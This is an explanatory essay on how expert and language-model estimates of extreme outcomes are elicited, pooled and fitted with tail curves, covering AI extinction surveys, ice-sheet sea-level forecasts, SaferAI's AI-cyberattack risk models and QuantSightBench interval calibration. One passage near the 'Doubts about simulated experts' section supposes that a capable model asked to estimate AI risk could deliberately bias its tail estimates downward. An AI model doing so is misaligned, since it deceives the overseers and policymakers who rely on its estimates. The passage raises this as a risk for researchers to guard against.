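An older survey asked AI researchers about extreme outcomes using both categories and direct questions. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, and Katja Grace and her co-authors published the results in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The answers predate most of the recent progress in AI and are now useful mainly as evidence about how question formats affect forecasts.

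Respondents first imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Each also received one of three direct questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
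| "Extremely bad", as one of five outcomes | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| The same, because humans can't control AI | 10% | 19% |

The median of 5% for the worst of five outcomes shows that a five-category question doesn't have to produce answers near 20%. The median was also 5% in the 2022 edition, although the mean was 14%.

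The direct answers are harder to reconcile. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than AI-caused extinction in general, yet its median was twice as high. Almost anyone would also call extinction or permanent disempowerment extremely bad, but the mean for the direct question was 16%, compared with 9% for the whole "extremely bad" category.

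Partition dependence could produce this second gap, because an equal share is 50% on a yes-or-no question and 20% on the outcome question. A belief of 5.5% with w at 0.24 would give 9% in one format and 16% in the other. Naming extinction in the question may also have brought vivid scenarios to mind, and either explanation fits the survey results. The median was 5% in both formats, so the higher mean came mostly from respondents who answered above the median.

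## Percentiles and pooling in expert estimates of ice-sheet loss

A quantile format lets an expert who fears an extreme result enter as large a number as she likes, unlike the severity levels in the surveys of AI risk. Climate scientists have used this format to estimate how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will raise sea level. If both melted completely, the sea would rise by about 65 metres. Continent-wide measurements of their losses began only in 1992, and computer models still simulate rapid ice loss poorly, so estimates of the worst outcomes rely heavily on expert judgement.

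### The two panels

Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall invited 26 leading specialists to answer a survey in 2010. Fourteen answered, and 13 of them answered again in 2012. They gave a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for how fast the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would each be raising sea level in 2100. In *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (2013), Bamber and Aspinall used the second-round answers to calculate a median rise of 29 cm between 2010 and 2100 and a 95th percentile of 84 cm. Between the two rounds, the upper estimate for West Antarctica rose from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year while the central estimate hardly changed, so a survey that asked only for best guesses would have missed the increase.

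A second panel of 22 experts met in early 2018 at workshops in Washington and near London. They estimated the same three percentiles for snowfall, meltwater runoff and the flow of ice into the ocean, for each ice sheet, at four dates and under two warming paths. The table shows some of the results that Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) published in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*.

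| Date and warming | Median | 83rd percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2100, 2 °C | 26 cm | 53 cm | 81 cm |
| 2100, 5 °C | 51 cm | 112 cm | 178 cm |
| 2200, 5 °C | 130 cm | 251 cm | 750 cm |
| 2300, 5 °C | 225 cm | 466 cm | 988 cm |

The 83rd percentile matters because the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, had limited its 2013 projections to a "likely range" from the 17th to the 83rd percentile. A coastal planner who saw only that range of the experts' estimates for 2200 would prepare for 2.5 metres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets, without knowing that the experts gave a 5% chance to 7.5 metres or more.

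The 2018 panel also estimated how likely one process is to exceed its 95th percentile if another has already done so. Three percentiles for each process don't provide this information, which is needed to add up the ice sheets' contributions correctly. For 2300 at 5 °C, the three separate 95th percentiles sum to 1,208 cm, but that would be the 95th percentile of the total only if all three ice sheets always reached their extremes together. In their supplement, Bamber and colleagues report a 95th percentile for the total of 966 cm using the experts' answers about dependence, and 823 cm if the ice sheets behave independently.

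### Cooke's classical model

Both studies gave some experts more weight than others, using a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s and named the classical model. Experts first answer test questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. One question was how much mass Iceland's main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–2010. The 2013 study had four test questions, fewer than Bamber and Aspinall wanted, and the 2018 panel had 16. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* describes the three remaining steps in full.

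The first step is a calibration score. An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which she has given probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst finds the share s of true answers that fell in each interval and computes

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions and the sum runs over the four intervals. For an expert whose percentiles are accurate, this quantity approximately follows a standard distribution, the chi-square with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. With 16 questions, three experts might score as follows:

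| True answers below her 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above her 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.006 |

The score counts misses without measuring their size, so a true value one millimetre above the 95th percentile counts the same as one ten metres above it. The score also rests on little evidence about the tail, since a perfectly calibrated expert answering 16 questions should expect 0.8 true values above her 95th percentile.

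Next comes an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extends it at both ends, usually by 10% of its length. He then spreads each expert's probability evenly within each of her four intervals. If r is the fraction of the whole range that an interval takes up, the score is

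Σ p ln(p/r)

averaged over the questions. Because only 5% of the probability lies in the top interval, changes there have little effect, and Cooke lists "tail insensitive" among the score's advantages.

Finally, the analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and sets the weight to zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. Without a cut-off, experts could sometimes gain weight by misstating their beliefs. In the 2018 panel, calibration scores ran from 0.52 down to about one in 70 million, while information scores differed only about threefold, so calibration largely determined the weights. Of the 20 experts Bamber and colleagues scored, eight met the cut-off of 0.01, and two of those eight held 58% of the weight.

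### How accurate the ranges are

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) collected 49 studies in which 530 experts answered test questions. Almost three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if all of them had been well calibrated.

The test is fairly lenient. With ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges capture the truth only 60% of the time, missing four times, can still score 0.10 if the misses fall evenly on both sides. An expert can also fail because her estimates are consistently too high or too low, so the failure rate doesn't translate directly into a coverage rate. But simple averages of the experts' distributions, which are much wider than most individual ones, tend to be well calibrated. This suggests that the main problem is that individual experts' ranges are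 too narrow. Language models' intervals have a similar problem.

Performance weighting helps on new questions, at least by the model's own measure. Cooke and colleagues repeatedly set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the result on the rest. The weighted combination beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, while average calibration was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54. That is a good trade for someone who wants a useful central range, but a more doubtful one for someone worried about the tail, because narrower ranges can mean lower upper percentiles. In an earlier calculation for 3 °C of warming by 2100, which treated the ice processes as independent, nine equally weighted experts gave a 95th percentile of 112 cm. Performance weighting kept only two of them and gave 72 cm.

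The weights can be unstable. When Cooke and colleagues reran the 2018 panel with every possible set of 13 of its 16 questions, eight experts received weight at least once. For seven of them, that weight ranged from zero to 100%. The 2019 paper's lower cut-off spread the weight across more experts, and dropping any single question had little effect on its scores. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their tests validate the method but not any particular set of weights.

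### The dispute over 84 centimetres

Bamber and Aspinall derived the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise from the 2013 panel's yearly rates for 2100, because the panel had not given one. They fitted a lognormal curve to each ice sheet's pooled percentiles, combined the curves using assumed correlations, and assumed that the rate would rise linearly from 2010. De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, showed how much the result depended on one detail of the fitted curve.

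A lognormal curve has a lowest possible value. Ordinarily this is zero, but an ice sheet can also grow and lower the sea, so the analyst has to shift the curve:

Y = τ + e^X

Here Y is the yearly rate, X is normally distributed, and τ is the lowest rate the fitted curve allows. Nobody had asked the experts for τ. Although τ is the lower limit, it affects the upper tail most, because moving it closer to the 5th percentile makes the curve more lopsided and stretches that tail.

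| Treatment of the 2013 answers | 95th percentile for 2010–2100 |
|---|---|
| De Vries and van de Wal's equal-weight method | 53 cm |
| Lognormal curves, τ = −3 mm a year for every ice sheet | 70 cm |
| Published estimate | 84 cm |
| Lognormal curves, τ chosen to match all three percentiles | 117 cm |

The published estimate and the 117 cm version both have a median of 29 cm, so a reader who compared only the medians would see no disagreement.

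De Vries and van de Wal also objected to the weighting. The weighted 95th percentiles for both parts of Antarctica were far above most experts' answers, because a few people with very high estimates had also earned high weights. De Vries and van de Wal instead treated all experts equally. They drew percentiles at random from the spread of the panel's answers, calculated the total rise many times, and reported the median result with a range to show how much the experts disagreed. For the 95th percentile, the middle half of the results ran from 38 to 77 cm.

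Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*. They corrected a claim that the weights had depended on experts' ratings of their own expertise, saying that only the test questions had counted. They also said that their software fitted a lognormal curve without requiring a separate choice of τ, and accepted that other curves were possible. This explains where 84 cm came from but doesn't answer the objection, because neither a software default nor a number chosen by hand represents an expert's belief.

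Their main argument was that the equal-weight method amounts to averaging the experts' percentiles, a practice that failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of the 33 panels on which they tested it. De Vries and van de Wal sampled from the answers and took a median, so the description doesn't quite fit. But both procedures combine the experts' values at a fixed probability, which can hide the full range of their disagreement. De Vries and van de Wal found that removing the highest and lowest answers moved their 95th percentile only from 53 to 52 cm. They count this as robustness, but it also means that one expert's warning would barely change the estimate.

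### Averaging percentiles and averaging probabilities

Cooke and colleagues illustrate the difference between averaging percentiles and averaging probabilities with two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either original range and contains values that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging probabilities means averaging, for each possible value, the two experts' probabilities that the outcome will exceed it. The result covers both ranges, so it preserves the experts' disagreement.

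Averaging percentiles can also produce estimates that are too high. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, because some experts had guessed far too high, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Some statisticians still recommend averaging percentiles, partly because averaging probabilities can give very wide ranges. But for rare catastrophes, a range that is too narrow is usually more dangerous than one that is too wide.

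### Beyond the 95th percentile

The three percentiles don't show how an expert would distribute the top 5% of her probability. The 2018 questionnaire included a question about whether any scenarios above the 95th percentile deserved attention, but it called for a description rather than numbers, so the analysts had to supply the shape of each expert's tail.

They did this with the same flat intervals that the information score uses. Suppose the panel's answers run from 0 to 100 cm, where 100 cm is the most worried expert's 95th percentile. The rule extends the range to 110 cm, so her top 5% falls between 100 and 110 cm and she is given no probability above that. A colleague with a 95th percentile of 40 cm has his top 5% spread evenly from 40 to 110 cm, which gives him a 0.7% chance of exceeding 100 cm whether or not he believes it. The rule therefore cuts off the most pessimistic expert's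 tail and may lengthen everyone else's.

Bamber and colleagues report a 99th percentile for total sea-level rise, including sources other than ice sheets. For 2100 at 5 °C of warming, it is 329 cm, compared with 238 cm at the 95th percentile. The 99th percentile reflects disagreement between experts and their answers about whether extremes occur together, but it also depends on how long the analysts made the tails.

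For West Antarctica in the 2013 study, the 95th percentile of the yearly rate is about 17 mm under the lognormal that matches all three percentiles and about 14 mm under the one with τ = −3. The 99th percentiles are about 47 mm and 21 mm.

A published range with no stated probabilities leaves even more to the analyst. Fuller, Wong and Keller (2017), in *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections*, took a range of 128 to 619 mm for Antarctica's contribution by 2100 and interpreted it in three ways, each similar to readings in earlier work. Their curves imply these probabilities:

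| Interpretation of the range | Chance of exceeding 500 mm | Chance of exceeding 619 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, all values equally likely | 24% | 0% |
| Normal, ends at two standard deviations | 15% | 2.3% |
| Beta, which also stops at both ends | 5% | 0% |

Bounded curves like the first and third are also common in risk models of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

### One expert at 10% and nine at 0.01%

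The choice of pooling method can change a tail probability as much as the choice of curve. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe. One says 10% and the other nine say 0.01%. An analyst could report the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the analyst multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result to a probability. The first column below shows the three results, and the other two show how they change if some of the experts revise their estimates.

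| Pooling rule | Original answers | The one expert says 50% | The nine say 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.02% | 0.025% | 0.0025% |
| Median | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the dissenter, whereas the median depends entirely on the majority and the geometric mean stays close to it. For rare events, the geometric mean is also vulnerable to rounding. If even one expert rounds her answer down to 0%, the pooled probability is zero, whatever the other nine believe.

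To choose between these figures, an analyst has to judge how likely the dissenter is to be right. If the analyst gives her one chance in ten, the estimate is 10% × 10% + 90% × 0.01%, or about 1%, the same as the mean. An estimate of 0.02% would mean giving her only about one chance in 1,000. Few people could justify being 99.9% sure that a qualified colleague is wrong about a poorly understood catastrophe, so the mean is the better starting point unless there is a specific reason to discount her answer.

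Bamber and colleagues removed two experts' answers from the 2018 panel because one had misread the baseline and the other had used different definitions of the ice processes. Four of the 22 experts had also counted the full volume of ice flowing into the ocean, although ice that already rests below sea level adds less than its full volume to the rise. One of the four had a large weight, so the researchers corrected that expert's Antarctic figures. They found the counting problem because they could ask the experts what they had meant, which isn't possible in an anonymous survey with no follow-up.

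A good record on test questions is a reason to take a dissenter seriously, because differences in skill are mostly real. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each of their 49 panels 1,000 times. If only luck were involved, two or three panels should have had average calibration above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. However, the experts showed this skill on ordinary measurements, and 16 questions about glaciers can't establish who is right about an event with a probability of 0.01%.

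The dissenter's reasons may be better evidence. Bamber and colleagues think the higher estimates in 2018 probably reflect, in part, research on marine ice-cliff instability, a process in which tall ice cliffs collapse after the floating shelves in front of them are gone. If nine experts rely on models that leave this process out, their agreement is worth much less than nine independent opinions. It counts for far more if they have studied the process and can explain why it won't happen. The 2018 panel as a whole gave upper estimates for Antarctica in 2100 that were higher than those of a model without cliff collapse and well below those of the same model with it.

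## Bounded curves in risk models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

The ice-sheet analysts had to extend each expert's distribution above the 95th percentile, and they ended every one slightly beyond the panel's most extreme answers. Analysts of AI risk have made a similar choice. In December 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published nine models of cyberattacks by people who use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the models, which estimate yearly damage in dollars. Every uncertain dollar amount in them follows a curve with a fixed upper limit.

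### Four factors and two benchmarks

The scenarios range from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a state agency that steals missile designs. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per successful attack

In the published example, criminal groups attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data until the victim pays. The groups also steal data and threaten to publish it. The researchers first estimated the factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help:

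| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

To succeed, an attack must complete nine uncertain steps, such as entering the network (60%) and running malicious code there (50%). Multiplying the nine most likely values gives a 6.4% chance of success. The example therefore implies about 128 successful attacks a year and a little over $100 million in damage.

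The models represent AI capability with two benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that earned their finders a reward. Experts imagine an AI system that can reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, then estimate each factor again for attackers who have that system. Murray and colleagues report results for the best systems of October 2025, which are now well out of date, and for a system that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

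### From four answers to a curve

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the exact questions. For each factor and each level of AI capability, an expert states:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. how confident she is, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the first two

As in the Delphi study of AI risks, the experts revise their answers after hearing one another's reasons, here at an online workshop. Letting them state their own confidence is meant to reduce the overconfidence that appears when people have to produce an interval of a set width.

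Software then turns each set of answers into a curve. It treats the best guess as the mode, the peak of the curve, because research on elicitation suggests that experts tend to report the most likely value whatever kind of central estimate they are asked for. For a probability, such as the chance of entering a network, the software fits a beta curve, a flexible shape that runs from 0 to 1. For a quantity, such as the number of groups or the size of a ransom, it fits a PERT curve. This is a beta curve stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b, and it dates from a 1962 paper on how long project tasks take. Its mean is

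(a + 4m + b) / 6

where m is the mode. Nobody asks the expert for a or b. The software chooses them so that the curve matches her plausible range as closely as possible, without letting a fall below zero.

The choice of the maximum, b, affects the mean as well as the tail. If a PERT curve for the number of criminal groups starts at zero, peaks at 10 and has its 95th percentile at 40, its maximum must be about 69. Its mean is then (0 + 4 × 10 + 69)/6, or about 18 groups, almost twice the most likely value.

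To estimate total damage, the software picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of her curves and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times (Monte Carlo sampling). This averages the experts' probabilities, so one pessimist on a panel of nine still supplies a ninth of the samples. In the ice-sheet studies, this pooling method best preserved disagreement.

Murray and colleagues chose beta curves partly because the curves are bounded, "completely preventing unrealistic or impossible estimates". That is a good reason to use them for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, but a weaker one for damage, since they use the PERT curve for quantities that have no natural bounds. In their methodology paper, they list lognormal and gamma curves as alternatives for costs, and say they left them out to keep the first version simple.

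### Where a PERT curve has to end

The upper limit can never be far above the expert's own high estimate. A beta curve has two shape parameters, here called p and q, and the PERT version sets them as follows:

p = 1 + 4(m − a)/(b − a)

q = 1 + 4(b − m)/(b − a)

Without the 4s, the two fractions add up to 1, so p and q always add up to 6. A PERT curve therefore can't combine a low median with a distant maximum by changing p and q separately, as an ordinary beta curve could.

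Among curves with no negative values, the upper tail is longest relative to the rest when a is zero and the peak is also at zero. Then p is 1, q is 5, and the chance of exceeding x is

(1 − x/b)⁵

Setting this to 5% gives x = 0.451b, so the maximum is 2.2 times the 95th percentile. For every other non-negative PERT curve, the maximum is a smaller multiple of the 95th percentile. The probability of any value above the maximum is zero.

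In extreme value theory, this formula is a generalized Pareto tail with a shape parameter ξ of −0.2, and every other PERT curve has a lower ξ. An analyst who picks a PERT curve has therefore ruled out a heavy tail before seeing any evidence. For comparison, the estimates of ξ for earthquakes and pandemics were around 1.5 and 1.6.

An expert who admits to more uncertainty gets a little more room. If the probability outside her range is split equally between its two ends, the maximum depends on her stated confidence like this:

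| Stated confidence | Percentile of her highest plausible value | Curve ends at no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75th | 4.1 times that value |
| 80% | 90th | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 95th | 2.2 times |
| 100% | 100th | that value itself |

The forecaster of AI damage put her 95th percentile at $200 million. A PERT curve for her forecast would end at $444 million or earlier, so it would give no probability to damage above $1 billion, which she gives a 1% chance. With her tail index of 1, 45% of the probability she puts above $200 million lies beyond $444 million.

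### An attack with a median cost of $1 million

Suppose an expert believes that a type of attack has a median cost of $1 million and a 95th percentile of $10 million. A lognormal curve can match both figures, as can a curve that is lognormal up to $10 million and has a Pareto tail with α = 1 above that. A PERT curve can't match both, because its 95th percentile is at most about 3.5 times its median. The table shows the widest PERT curve that matches the median and the widest that matches the 95th percentile.

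| Curve | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding $20 million | Chance of exceeding $100 million | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $1 million | $10 million | 1.6% | 1 in 2,000 | $2.7 million |
| Pareto tail above $10 million | $1 million | $10 million | 2.5% | 1 in 200 | $4.4 million* |
| PERT, matching the median | $1 million | $3.5 million | 0 | 0 | $1.3 million |
| PERT, matching the 95th percentile | $2.9 million | $10 million | 1 in 107,000 | 0 | $3.7 million |

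*If no attack can cost more than $1 billion. Without a cap, the average is infinite.

The first PERT curve ends at $7.7 million and the second at $22 million. If an expert's beliefs are lognormal, even the second curve excludes attacks that account for about a fifth of her expected cost.

The second PERT curve makes every cost above $22 million impossible, but its mean is still higher than the lognormal's because its median is nearly three times as high. SaferAI's method would produce something close to this curve. It elicits the most likely value, which is only about $140,000 for the lognormal, and a PERT curve that peaks there and reaches its 95th percentile at $10 million has to put far too much probability on costs of a few million dollars. A bounded curve can therefore overstate ordinary losses while ruling out extreme ones, and someone who sees only the mean won't notice either error.

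### Averages and individual attacks

SaferAI's curves describe how unsure an expert is about an average, not individual attacks. The language models that took part were explicitly told to give a 90% interval that reflects confidence in the estimate rather than variation within a population.

Murray and colleagues estimated an average ransom of $165,000 per successful attack, assuming that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. Their range, from a 5th percentile of $50,000 to a 95th percentile of $400,000, is for the average over all successful attacks, so individual payments can fall outside it. The most common payment is zero, because 70% of victims pay nothing, and the average among those who pay is above the 95th percentile.

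Individual ransoms look much more skewed than any PERT curve. In a survey by the security company Sophos, which Murray and colleagues cite, companies of the relevant size reported a median demand of $330,000 and a mean of $1.7 million, about five times as high. The mean of a non-negative PERT curve is at most 1.3 times its median.

A bounded curve is easier to defend for an average loss than for a single loss. If losses are thin-tailed, the average over a hundred attacks varies much less than the loss from one attack. But with a heavy tail, a single attack can account for most of the year's total, and an expert who thinks about typical cases will underestimate the average too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al.) says its method likely underestimates total risk when distributions have fat tails, because its estimates capture only uncertainty about the mean, and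 it recommends modelling tail risks separately. The cyber report says that damage per attack probably has such a tail and that people find it hard to judge extreme events intuitively. It also suggests that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given level of harm to an expected value.

This omission matters more when there are many attacks. Suppose 128 attacks succeed each year, as implied by the ransomware example, and their median cost is $1 million. (Only the number of attacks comes from that example, because its companies are too small to lose $100 million each.) If the costs are independent, the chance that at least one attack in a year costs more than $100 million is about 6% with the lognormal curve and 47% with the Pareto tail. With either PERT curve, the chance is zero for any number of attacks.

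Limits on the separate factors don't tightly limit their product. If all the quantities in the ransomware example reached 2.2 times their 95th percentiles and every attempt succeeded, yearly damage would exceed $400 billion. But the models can reach very high totals only when several factors are high at once, and never through a single enormous attack.

As with the ice sheets, the tail of the total depends on whether the factors tend to be high together. SaferAI's software captures part of this relationship by drawing all the factors in a sample from the same expert and for the same level of AI capability, but it misses the rest. For example, a higher chance of success would probably attract more criminals, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the models leave this connection out.

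### Nine people and five personas

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make about 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds for the ransomware model alone, so the human panel covered only that model. For the other eight risk models, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a simulated panel. It gave Claude five personas, including a network defender, a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst, and collected one set of answers from each. The simulated panel also answered the questions for the ransomware model, so the two panels can be compared on that model.

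| | Nine human experts | Five simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | | Within 6% of the humans on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Quantities | | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Disagreement within the panel | Larger | Smaller |
| Tail of total damage as AI improves | Grows heavier | No clear pattern |

The two panels thus agreed on the factors that have natural limits but disagreed on those that don't, which matter most for the tail. Multiplying the factors compounds these differences, so the human panel expected AI to raise total damage much more than the simulated panel did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

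The human panel's total was so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile. Since no individual PERT curve has a heavy tail, this shape came from multiplying several uncertain factors and combining experts who disagreed. A panel of similar personas disagrees much less. Murray and colleagues suggest that the personas may have been too alike. They also found that a second round of answers didn't noticeably change the quality of the estimates.

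The instructions may also have lowered the simulated estimates. The network defender's profile calls for conservative estimates of what attackers can do. The published prompt for success probabilities instructs the model to allow for AI errors that make failure more likely, and the model also receives a general warning that it has been overconfident in the past. The simulated intervals were narrower than the human ones, at least at high levels of AI capability, even though a warning about overconfidence should widen them.

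In two of the nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, estimated damage was lower with the AI of October 2025 than with no AI. One reason was that the simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The other was that their intervals were often narrower and more symmetric than the ranges for the world without AI. In the earlier example of the criminal groups, a range from zero to 69 attackers with a peak at 10 has a mean of 18. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely number but gives a curve from 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10, which cuts estimated damage by 45%.

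Both panels could be far off, because no data exist on how much an AI system with a given benchmark score increases cybercrime. One human expert gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently overlooking that figure, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability. For each human expert, the researchers also calculated the correlation between the width of the intervals and the distance of the best guesses from the panel's average. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were hardly less certain when their guesses were far from the average.

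A cybersecurity expert reviewed all the simulated estimates for implausible values. In an earlier test of this kind of review, the researchers altered three of 12 probabilities in a risk model, wrote false justifications for them and warned a reviewer that some values might be fake. He objected to all three, but called two of them only "a little high". Because the altered values were all probabilities, the experiment didn't test whether a reviewer would notice a damage curve that ended too soon.

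### Doubts about simulated experts

A 2026 workshop brought together 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance to discuss methods like SaferAI's. Jackson, Raman and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, report on the workshop in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Participants were wary of simulated experts but wanted them tested, because few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity or biological weapons, and their time is expensive.

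According to Jackson and colleagues, earlier tests by SaferAI found that the simulated estimates were internally coherent and moved in plausible directions. Estimates with both properties can still be wrong. They can rise sensibly with AI capability, for example, but be ten times too low at every level. Comparing them with human answers can't show whether they are correct, because groups of human experts also disagree with one another.

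Jackson and colleagues also raise a problem of circularity, since the systems estimating the danger have the same basic design as those being assessed. A more capable model might recognise that its answers will affect how people judge AI, and its estimates could then be biased, perhaps deliberately. Such a bias would be especially hard to detect for tail risks, because lowering the highest plausible value would change the most likely value very little, and decades might pass before any outcome contradicted the lower figure.

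They also expect policymakers to trust simulated experts less than human ones, even if the two are equally accurate. They recommend combining automated estimates with human oversight and checking them against outside data where possible. The comparison between panels suggests that simulated experts could supply many of the step-by-step probabilities in SaferAI's models, where their estimates came close to the human panel's. The scarce human experts could then concentrate on estimating the number of attackers and the damage.

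Workshop participants also said that current risk models may be only lower bounds, because they cover a small part of what could go wrong. A lower bound can still help a company compare two safeguards, but it can't establish that a risk is acceptably small. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If an analyst modeled the cost of a single attack with a PERT curve whose 95th percentile was below $450 million, the estimated chance of reaching the law's $1 billion threshold would be exactly zero.

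## Intervals and quantiles from language models

SaferAI's simulated experts gave narrower intervals than its human experts, but there was no data to show which panel was closer to the truth. Other researchers have tested language models on questions with known answers and found that the models' intervals are too narrow on average, as most human experts' are. But on quantities that grow fast and then collapse, the more capable models sometimes err enormously in the other direction, and these errors don't show up in some common scores.

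### 90% intervals in QuantSightBench

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 language models 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver market's supply deficit in 2025 or the number of confirmed deaths in an airliner crash. They generated the questions from news articles, chose ones whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and used only models whose training data ended before that period. For each question, each model gave a median and the two ends of a 90% interval.

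The models saw the question alone, with a short background note, or with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles. Even with the search tool, no model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. Searching helped the weaker open-weight models most and the leading models only a little, so a lack of recent news explains little of the leading models' shortfall. The models widened their intervals on questions where their estimates were worse, but not by enough.

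A shortfall of this size can make the implied tail probabilities far too low. If Gemini's misses fell equally on both sides, about 10.5% of outcomes exceeded its stated 95th percentile, which was therefore closer to a 90th percentile. If a language model made the same mistake in reporting the forecaster's beliefs about AI damage, its upper bound would be about $80 million instead of her true 95th percentile of $200 million. A lognormal curve through $80 million and her median of $3 million gives damage above $1 billion a 0.18% chance, less than a fifth of her 1%. It gives damage above $100 billion one chance in 11 million. The lognormal curve through her correct 95th percentile already gave too low a probability there, 0.002%, and the narrower interval reduces it by a further factor of more than 200.

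### The interval score

Coverage alone rewards absurdly wide intervals, since a range from zero to infinity contains every positive answer. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also use the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler published in 1972. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer end, if y is outside)

Here α is the probability left outside the interval, not a tail index. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20 to the score. Lower scores are better.

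The score is proper. Raising the upper end by one dollar adds one dollar of width but removes 20 dollars of penalty whenever the outcome is higher still. The two effects balance when the chance of a higher outcome is one in 20, so the best upper end is the forecaster's true 95th percentile. Her beliefs about how outcomes are distributed above that point don't affect the best interval. A forecaster whose tail index is 1 above $200 million and another whose tail index is 3 should submit the same interval.

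Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms of the bounds and the outcome before scoring, so that questions with answers in the millions don't dominate those with single-digit answers. An interval from 100 to 1,000 then scores 2.3 if it contains the outcome, 16.2 if the outcome is 2,000 and 48.4 if it is 10,000. Coverage would count both misses equally.

Coverage and interval score can rank models differently. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (74.6% against 75.3%) but a clearly better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were fairly wide and still missed about a third of the answers.

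### Large numbers, confidence levels and effort

Coverage fell as the quantities grew. Most models' intervals covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10. For answers above 100,000, most covered less than 65% and several less than half.

Part of this decline may come from mistakes other than overconfidence. A model that answers in millions when the question asks for single units is wrong by a factor of a million, which adds about 276 to its interval score. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 23.7 on very large quantities, and one such mistake in every 12 questions would be enough to produce that average. Sorting questions by the size of their answers also makes any forecaster look worse on the largest quantities, because those include more upward surprises.

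The intervals depended on the requested confidence level too. When the prompt stated no level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. As the level rose, all three models widened their intervals, but their coverage fell further short of the target. The shortfall was largest for the 95% intervals, which reach furthest into the tail.

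More reasoning before answering usually helped, though not always. The table shows coverage when the models had background notes but no search tool.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
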